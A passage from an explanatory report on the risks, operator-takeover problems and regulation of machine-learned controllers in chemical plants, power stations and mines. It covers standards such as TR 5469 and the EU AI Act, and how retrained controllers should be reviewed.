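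An optimizer could create this habit by running close to a limit because that is most profitable. In the earlier temperature example, engineers allowed 1 per cent of readings above the operating limit. If an alarm is set at that limit, it will sound for about 14 minutes on an ordinary day. Operators will soon learn that it usually means nothing, and they may respond too slowly when there is a real problem. Chemical Engineering Progress' *Plug Holes in Swiss Cheese Model* (2017) argues that people often wrongly blame operators for failures caused by badly designed alarm systems.

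### Taking over from the controller

Even when the pressure rises slowly, the reactor's operator has only 15 minutes between the alarm and the trip, which may be too little for someone who has only been watching. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) points out that operators who control a plant by hand may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before they take over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to replace an automatic controller gets no such preparation.

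Monitoring a plant is also hard to do well. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Plants therefore rely on automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm has failed.

A good controller can also hide a developing fault. If dirt slowly blocks the reactor's cooling jacket, the controller opens the water valve further to compensate. The temperature stays flat for weeks while the valve goes from half open to fully open. When the temperature rises and the alarm sounds, the operator takes over a reactor with no spare cooling.

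Manual skill matters most when an operator has to take over from the controller. Bainbridge describes studies in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing around the target. Physical skills fade without practice, so someone who has supervised an automatic plant for years may control it like a beginner. An operator who overcorrects will also find it hard to tell whether a swing comes from the fault or from the corrections.

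Bainbridge's argument is well reasoned, but she did not measure how quickly plant operators lose their skill. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review with case studies from three fields, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the problems she described remained.

Learned controllers can run a plant in ways that no operator has tried, as the one at Yokkaichi did. If a controller fails in such a state, taking over may be harder because the operators may never have run the plant by hand from there. It would be harder still if each operator covered more of the plant, as Honeywell expects with the product it tested at Borouge. One faulty software update could then return several units to manual control at once.

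### Where automation helps operators

The case for automation is also strong. Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* (2021) describes a test with 11 working operators from a Canadian ethylene plant. On a detailed simulator, they had to isolate part of the plant after a refrigeration compressor stopped. They also had to find a valve that the display showed as closed but was still open.

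Each operator worked through four versions of the emergency, with and without automation and with and without a better alarm system. The automation cut the moves each operator had to make from about 120 to 8, and the better alarm system cut alarms from about 250 to 5. Both reduced the workload that operators reported. The automation also reduced the gas sent to the flare, but the alarm system made little difference to it. Overall, response time, workload and flaring fell by 35 to 70 per cent.

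These are large effects, and the participants did this job for a living. However, they already knew the automation, which the plant had used for about 20 years, and they knew a valve would fail. Only the valve failed, so the test shows how much working automation helps but not how well people cope when the automation fails.

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, came closer to testing a takeover. They recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant, and analyzed the results of 87. One group had ordinary alarms and paper procedures. The second had alarms ranked by priority, the third also had procedures on a screen, and the fourth also had an AI assistant. The assistant, described in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), combined RL with a Bayesian network,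 a model of how likely different causes and effects are. The assistant identified faults early and suggested steps to correct them.

In two simpler emergencies involving pressure in a methanol tank, participants with the assistant reacted and recovered faster than those who had only the ranked alarms and on-screen procedures. In the third emergency, the automatic cooling control failed and participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes during a flood of alarms. The assistant made no significant difference to errors or to how badly this emergency ended.

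The groups compared had only 21 people each, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Ranking the alarms did significantly reduce errors in the hardest emergency, but this was one of about 30 comparisons between the first two groups, and one or two of those would probably look significant by chance. Neither experiment followed operators long enough to measure skill loss.

Texas City also provides some support for automation. Ten minutes before the liquid overflowed, the faulty level transmitter still read 78 per cent. An ordinary level controller in automatic mode, with a target of 50 per cent, would therefore have opened the outlet valve that the operator had closed.

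### Precautions after commissioning

Owners should count trips and near-trips from the day a learned controller takes over, and compare them with the old controller's record. It takes years to establish a good record, but problems can show up quickly. If the controller causes an average of one trip in ten years, the chance of two or more in its first year is only about 1 in 200. A second trip caused by the controller in that year is a good reason to switch back to the old one until engineers have found out why. Near-trips, such as pressure alarms at 11.5 bar, are more common and can give an earlier warning. Owners should also check that the counting works, since BP's program at Texas City recorded nothing about the level in the column.

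The trip needs its own sensors and valves, and the learned controller should have no way to change the trip's settings. After Buncefield, the official investigation board called for independent, automatic overflow prevention in its *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites*. With separate sensors, software can also compare the readings and warn operators when they disagree. It can check the flow into a vessel against the flow out and the change in level, which could have revealed the false readings at both sites.

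Operators need practice at running the plant themselves. Bainbridge suggests a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator training where that is impractical. Half an hour in a 12-hour shift is about 4 per cent, so this practice would reduce a controller's saving of $2 million a year by about $83,000. Manual practice also carries some risk, so operators should practise for rare emergencies on a simulator. The exercises should start from the unusual states that the learned controller produces. At Texas City, operators had no simulator for practising startups, and BP had cut the central training staff from 28 people to eight.

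Engineers should also limit how close to a trip the controller may run, based on how long people need to respond. Suppose the reactor's operators need 15 minutes and the controller's worst plausible mistake would raise the pressure by 0.2 bar a minute. The alarm then has to sound 3 bar below the trip, at 10 bar, which is the top of the normal range. If engineers restrict the controller's moves so that the pressure rises by at most 0.1 bar a minute, they can leave the alarm at 11.5 bar. They should enforce these limits outside the learned software and review any request to relax them as a change to the plant, because the owner will have a financial reason to ask.

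## What do standards bodies and regulators require of AI in these plants?

Few binding rules deal specifically with AI in hazardous plants. A chemical works that installs a learned controller must follow the same process-safety law as before, and the main international documents on AI in safety systems are voluntary. The EU's AI Act will add specific duties from December 2027, but it mostly leaves out chemical works, refineries and mines.

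### AI in the trip or in the controller

If a neural network replaced the trip in the example reactor, closing the feed valves based on sensor readings, the owner would need evidence that it fails no more than once in 100 demands. If it replaced the temperature controller and the ordinary trip stayed in place, the main new question would be how often the network causes the trip to act. Companies have not reported using any of the controllers described above as a trip.

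ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), or TR 5469 for short, covers both designs, as well as AI tools that help engineers develop safety systems. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It classifies AI by its relation to the safety function (the examples here are for the reactor):

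| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example | Learning during operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, can decide automatically | Network that closes the feed valves | No |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, no automatic decisions | Network that looks for faults in the trip's sensors | No |
| B1, B2 | Used only to develop the safety system | Tool that helps write the trip's software | No |
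| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Controller that changes how often the trip has to act | No |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | Controller that cannot cause a demand | Possible |

A learned controller that runs the reactor would normally be at level C, because its mistakes can cause demands on the trip. Giving the trip its own sensor and valve keeps it reliable but doesn't reduce the number of demands, so the controller stays at level C. It would move to level D only if engineers restricted it so tightly that nothing it did could affect the trip. On this reading, a controller that retrained every day on the live plant, as BCOOLER did, would not be acceptable at the reactor.

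TR 5469 also classifies AI technology by how well engineers can verify it. Existing functional safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional tests and design measures, and nobody yet knows which tests and measures would be enough for Class III. The software libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, but the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III. Any class is acceptable at level D. At the other levels there is no accepted way to use Class III, so the owner of a Class III network would have to find a way to verify it, restrict it further or choose a simpler one.

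The design measures include the fixed limits, barrier functions and simpler backup controllers described earlier. If the limits are too tight, the AI behaves like the limiter, and the owner gains nothing from using AI.

TR 5469 is a technical report, which contains information but no requirements, so a plant can't comply with it or violate it. Its classification is only an example. The standards that do set requirements contain little about AI, and some forbid it. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults in safety software at SIL 2 and above. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, that recommendation is under review for future editions.

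### The drafts of TS 22440

ISO and IEC are writing a technical specification, TS 22440, which can contain requirements. It started as a single document, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements*, and now has three parts, which cover requirements, guidance and examples. Specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing the series together, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*.

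Part 1 will set requirements for the same three uses of AI as TR 5469, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. Companies are supposed to use Part 1 together with the ordinary functional safety standards, so a process plant would still need to follow IEC 61511. The project pages describe the scope of each part but not the individual requirements, so it is unclear what evidence a plant would need for a level C controller.

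The comment period on the committee draft of part 3 closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. Drafts at this stage can still change a lot. The published specification will be voluntary unless a law, regulator, insurer or contract requires it, but regulators can give a voluntary standard considerable force. HSE does this when its inspectors compare British sites with IEC 61511.

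### Which plants does the AI Act reach?

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. This group can therefore include AI in a power station, but it does not list chemical works, refineries or mines. Evonik's COMPAS system at Marl and Antwerp would fall outside it because those plants make a chemical. A power station that serves only one refinery is harder to classify, as is a plant that cleans natural gas before it enters the public network.

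Even at a power station, the requirements apply only if the controller counts as a safety component. The EU amended the definition of that term in July 2026, and Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the new text. An AI system is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. AI that companies use solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimization does not count, unless its failure or malfunction "would endanger health and safety".

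A learned controller for a coal boiler could fit either description. Its purpose is to save fuel, but a serious error could cause a furnace explosion. The introduction to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), emphasizes the provider's intended purpose for the system. An older passage in the AI Act's introduction says that safety components of critical infrastructure protect it but aren't necessary for it to function. That would exclude most controllers, since a boiler can't run without one. These introductions help courts interpret the articles but cannot override them.

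The answer may also depend on whether the other safeguards count. In the reactor example, the controller fails once in ten years, but only 1 in 10,000 of those failures gets past both the trip and the relief valve. Someone who ignores these safeguards would conclude that a controller failure endangers people, while someone who includes them could conclude that it usually just stops production. The amended definition doesn't settle whether to include them, and suppliers have an obvious reason to do so.

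The duties for high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure will apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. The law firm Cooley attributes the delay mainly to missing technical standards. The duties include managing risks, checking the quality of training data, keeping logs, allowing human oversight and documenting how the system works. The provider checks its own compliance, without an outside assessor.

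Every company that provides AI or uses it in its operations, including those that run chemical works and mines, must already take measures to support its staff's knowledge of AI, taking into account where they will use it. Since the amendment, the company does not have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

### Machines and pressure equipment

AI can also count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside safety assessment under certain EU laws. These laws cover pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres, including mines with methane. An AI-based safety device for a pressure vessel could therefore come under the AI Act even in a chemical works. The duties for such products start on August 2, 2028, and fall mainly on the maker. An optimizer that an owner adds to a plant's control system will often not be part of any such product.

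A separate law, Regulation 2023/1230, applies to machinery from January 20, 2027. It covers compressors, crushers and conveyors, for example, but a whole refinery would not normally count as one machine. An outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". A learned controller that only saves electricity on a compressor would usually not need this assessment, but one that decides when to stop the compressor to protect people might.

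The 2026 amendment removed most of the AI Act's direct requirements for machinery. Instead, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) requires the European Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery law. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* says those requirements must apply from August 2, 2028. EUROGIP, a French organization that works on occupational risks, expects that manufacturers will in principle no longer need separate assessments under the two laws.

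### Britain, the United States and China

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. HSE applies existing health and safety law to AI and expects companies to assess and control the risks wherever AI affects safety. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), published by the IET, a British engineering institution, describes how companies might do this. They normally show that a system is safe by following established standards. Where no suitable standard exists, they can argue from first principles, and the IET recommends a precautionary approach if the consequences could be severe. Former inspectors from HSE and the nuclear regulator contributed to the document, but it is not official policy.

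In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies from several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and networks that run physical equipment. The agencies advise owners to understand the risks of AI, check whether they need it, set up governance and testing, keep humans overseeing the system, and make sure it can fail safely. They also advise against letting large language models make safety decisions. The document is guidance and creates no new legal duties.

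The nuclear regulators of the US, Britain and Canada published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, in September 2024. It recommends judging an AI system by how much autonomy it has and what would happen if it failed. The paper doesn't change any country's rules, but each reactor already has a binding license. In the US, an operator must get approval before making a change that would more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident.

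China's main policies on AI in these industries promote its use. In 2024, the National Mine Safety Administration and other departments set a target for "intelligent" mines to account for at least 60 per cent of coal capacity by 2026. A 2025 plan for AI in energy called for at least five specialized large models by 2027, in areas such as power generation, coal, oil and gas. The officials who set these targets see automation partly as a way to keep people out of dangerous places, which is a safety benefit. But the targets don't specify what evidence a mine needs before a learned controller can reduce the airflow. Owners must still follow binding work-safety law and mine-safety rules, whatever kind of controller they use, but China's versions of IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 are recommended standards.

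### What happens when a controller is retrained?

Suppose the reactor's controller has run well for a year, and engineers retrain it with new data after a maintenance shutdown. Retraining changes only the numbers inside the neural network, not the code, the sensors or the permitted range of each setpoint. The new network can still choose actions that the old one never took, yet a manager might treat the change like replacing a valve with an identical one.

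| Rules | Who reviews the change | Main evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA rule, US | The employer | Technical reason and effect on safety | Binding for covered processes |
| Seveso III, EU | The company, which tells the authorities if it updates its safety report | Proof that it has taken all necessary measures | Binding for covered sites |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider, who may now be the plant owner | New assessment if the modification is substantial | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
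| US nuclear license | The operator, and in some cases the regulator | Written evaluation of accident risks | Binding |
| TR 5469 | The developer | Repeated tests linked to the hazard study | Voluntary |

None of these rules mentions a new set of network weights. Retraining should count as a program revision under OSHA's guidance, because it changes what the program does. But the guidance is not binding, so an employer could argue that the program is the same.

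The AI Act leaves room for a similar argument. SRD Rechtsanwälte explain that a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date is generally subject to the Act's duties only if its design changes significantly afterward. A supplier could retrain an old controller every year and argue that its design had not changed. For newer systems, the provider can describe planned changes in the original assessment, and those changes do not require a new assessment.

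An owner who substantially modifies a high-risk controller bought from a supplier can become its legal provider. The original supplier must then hand over the necessary documents, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. This would help an owner who has to test a retrained network that someone else originally built.

### What evidence should the review require?

TR 5469 is more useful here than most of the binding rules because it covers how retraining can go wrong. Adding a safeguard to a neural network may affect its other safeguards. For example, if engineers retrain the reactor's controller on more simulated cases of a stuck cooling valve, it may handle stuck valves better but respond worse when the stirrer fails. They therefore need to repeat all the safety tests, not just those for the problem they meant to fix.

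The Bureau of Indian Standards text gives four questions for choosing the test data:

- Do the data include every safety-relevant scenario from the hazard study?
- Do they cover the reasonable variations of each scenario?
- Are there enough examples, and are they varied enough?
- Do small, expected changes in the inputs leave the results stable?

For the reactor, these data would include every cause of lost cooling listed in the hazard study, each at different temperatures and feed rates. The tests should use data that were not used in training. If 3,000 independent simulated upsets produce no failures, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate on such upsets is below 1 in 1,000. At one minute each, the tests would take 50 hours on one computer, so running them after each retraining is practical. But they can't reveal an upset that the hazard study missed or a mistake in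 the simulator.

Reinforcement learning makes test results harder to judge, because engineers often don't know the right action in each situation. TR 5469 suggests comparing the controller with a well-tested alternative on the same inputs. At the reactor, that could be the old rule-based controller. Comparing two neural networks trained on the same data is a weaker test, because both may have missed the same situations.

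Engineers also need to know which version of the controller is running. The IET recommends version control for the data, the algorithm and third-party software, as well as the plant's own code. If a retrained controller starts to cause trips, engineers can restore the previous version and find out what changed.

A full review would be impractical for a controller that retrains every day. The owner could instead approve a retraining procedure in advance, with fixed tests and limits that the learned software can't change. The original hazard study would have to assume the worst actions those limits allow. A retrained network then couldn't do anything more extreme than the study considered, but it could still choose risky actions more often. The owner would also need to count demands on the trip after each update and stop retraining if they increased.

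Reviewers of the change should include an operator, someone who understands the reactor and someone who understands the learned software. At least one reviewer should not depend on the project's savings. Binding process-safety rules already require some of this expertise, but they do not generally require a regulator to approve each new version of the software.

### Is existing law enough?

The case for relying on existing law is that it already covers the hazard, and the duty to prevent an accident doesn't depend on the type of controller. Rules written for one kind of AI can also become outdated quickly or subject harmless software to expensive duties. The European Union cited the burden on harmless software as a reason for narrowing the definition of a safety component.

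Supporters of AI-specific rules argue that general duties don't tell engineers how to meet them. The IET describes a gap between the methods safety standards recommend and how developers build AI. Besides restricting careless suppliers, a clear standard could help careful ones. Some of the demand comes from companies that want to use AI, and BSI says the lack of comprehensive requirements in the main functional safety standards makes it difficult for industries to adopt the technology.

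For a learned controller with an independent trip, the process-safety argument seems stronger. An owner who applies existing rules thoroughly would review retraining, check the trip and investigate any extra demands on it. The main weakness is that an owner can avoid much of this by treating retraining as routine maintenance. A short binding rule could fix this by naming retraining as a change and requiring owners to record demands on the trip before and after it. The rule would apply to chemical works and mines as well as power stations, and nobody would have to decide whether an optimizer is a safety component.

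AI inside the trip needs more specific rules. If a network has replaced the conventional trip, that trip is no longer there to catch the network's mistakes. There is also not yet an accepted way to show that a Class III network is reliable enough.
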